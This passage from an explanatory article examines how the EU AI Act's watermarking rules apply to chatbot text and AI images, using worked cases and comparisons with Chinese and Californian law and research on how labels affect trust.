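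A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey the Act and convince the authorities that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them point by point with the code's. Signatories can rely on the code's measures, and authorities may take this into account when they set a fine.

xAI shows that the law can influence companies outside the code. In August, Koopman (2026), in *ChatGPT might follow Claude's watermark pledge*, reported that its chatbot Grok looked set to take a different approach from its rivals. But the company then announced that it would watermark Grok's text from 7 November, and it cited the AI Act as the reason. The watermark is on worldwide for developers who use Grok through its API, but a team's administrator can turn it off for a particular model, according to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026).

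Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI has the opposite default for developers, who must turn the watermark on themselves. In both cases, a business that builds its own chatbot on the model and offers it in Europe under its own name becomes the provider. If the watermark is off and the business adds no other suitable mark, it is breaking the law. When the watermark is off by default, compliance therefore depends on thousands of small companies knowing the rules.

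By the December deadline, the largest chatbot companies had begun to mark text, but the public could check little of it. Scott Aaronson, who proposed one of the early text watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors, according to *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026). Ball makes a similar complaint, calling the result "Machine-Only Transparency". The code permits these limits on public checking, but Mistral's public detector shows that a company can do without them.

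### An essay, a home-made image and a screenshot

Suppose a student in Lyon has ChatGPT write an essay of 800 tokens, and OpenAI has already turned on the watermark for her account. The essay is long enough to need a mark, and the mark survives when she pastes the text into her document. She doesn't have to label the essay, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use, and the Commission names homework as an example. Her school may still forbid such an essay. Her teacher can't check it on a public website, but the code guarantees access for educational organisations with a legitimate need. If she has a model that doesn't watermark its output rewrite the essay, the check will probably find no watermark, even though OpenAI complied with the law.

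The law does much less to ensure marking when someone generates a picture at home with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The marking duty applies to open-source AI systems, but a model alone isn't a complete system, so whoever publishes only the model doesn't have to build in a watermark, though the Commission encourages it. A company that turns the model into an app must mark the app's output. But a person who runs the software on a home computer also controls the part that adds the mark. The code of practice asks makers of open-source systems only to advise users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata marks.

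Even a signature from such a program is weak evidence. The code accepts that software on a home computer may be unable to keep its signing key secret, and anyone who obtained the key could sign other pictures with it.

The Act also doesn't require a label if the picture is a deepfake of a politician and its maker posts it on social media in a personal capacity. Other laws, such as those on defamation, may still apply. A viewer who suspects a fake has to rely on forensic detection.

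The two-layer design works better for screenshots. If someone screenshots a ChatGPT picture and posts it, the metadata is gone but the SynthID watermark should still be there. Anyone who suspects the picture is AI-generated can upload it to OpenAI's or Google's checker. But the AI Act doesn't require the platform to look for the watermark or tell anyone about it. The guidelines only "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks and help users detect AI content. The EU's Digital Services Act does, however, require the largest platforms to address the risks such content creates.

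### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms a much larger role than the EU's Act does. Companies that generate content must put hidden labels in the metadata and add visible or audible ones to content that could mislead the public. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If a file has no hidden label but the user declares it AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform finds other traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. These labels could help the viewer of a screenshot, who may get no notice at all under the EU's Act. But China only encourages watermarks, so the platform may have to rely on a visible label or forensic traces. A false alarm would put a public notice on someone's genuine photograph.

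California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 August, the same day as the European rules. It covers images, video and audio but not text, and only systems with more than a million monthly users. The makers of these systems must embed a hidden disclosure, offer users the option of a visible one and provide a free public detector. The law also tries to cover open-weight models. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly host generative systems that fail to embed the disclosure. This may make unmarked models harder to find, but it can't stop people who run a model on their own computer from changing the software to remove the marking, and it can't recall copies already downloaded.

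### Whether marks make unmarked fakes look genuine

Critics of labelling worry that people who get used to seeing labels on AI content will trust unlabelled content. This would help anyone who uses a generator that doesn't mark its output to deceive people.

Such trust would be partly rational, because an unmarked picture would be much less likely than the average picture to be AI-made. But it could also be more likely to be a deliberate fake. Suppose that half of 10,000 pictures are AI-made and that 90% of those carry a mark that viewers can see. Only 500 of the 5,500 unmarked pictures, or about 9%, are then AI-made, compared with 50% of the whole collection. If 100 of the AI pictures are meant to deceive and their makers have avoided marks on all of them, deceptive pictures make up 1% of the whole collection but 1.8% of the unmarked part.

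Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with fact-checkers' warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In an experiment with more than 5,000 people, warnings on some false headlines made those headlines slightly less believable, but made the headlines without a warning more believable than they were when no headlines had warnings. In a second experiment, people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

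Readers treat a label saying that a headline is AI-generated somewhat like a warning that it is disputed. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, though the effect was a third as large as that of labeling them false. An honest publisher may therefore lose some trust by labeling an accurate AI illustration, a penalty that a forger avoids by leaving off the label.

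The marks required by Article 50(2) are invisible, so they can't give people false confidence in unmarked content until platforms turn them into visible labels, which is also when they become useful to most people. The second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues suggests that platforms should verify genuine content as well, so that an unlabelled picture looks unchecked instead of approved. Content Credentials from cameras could do this for photographs, but few pictures have them yet, and the Nikon case shows that they can be wrong. Until they are common, a platform that labels AI pictures should also explain that it can't recognise all of them.
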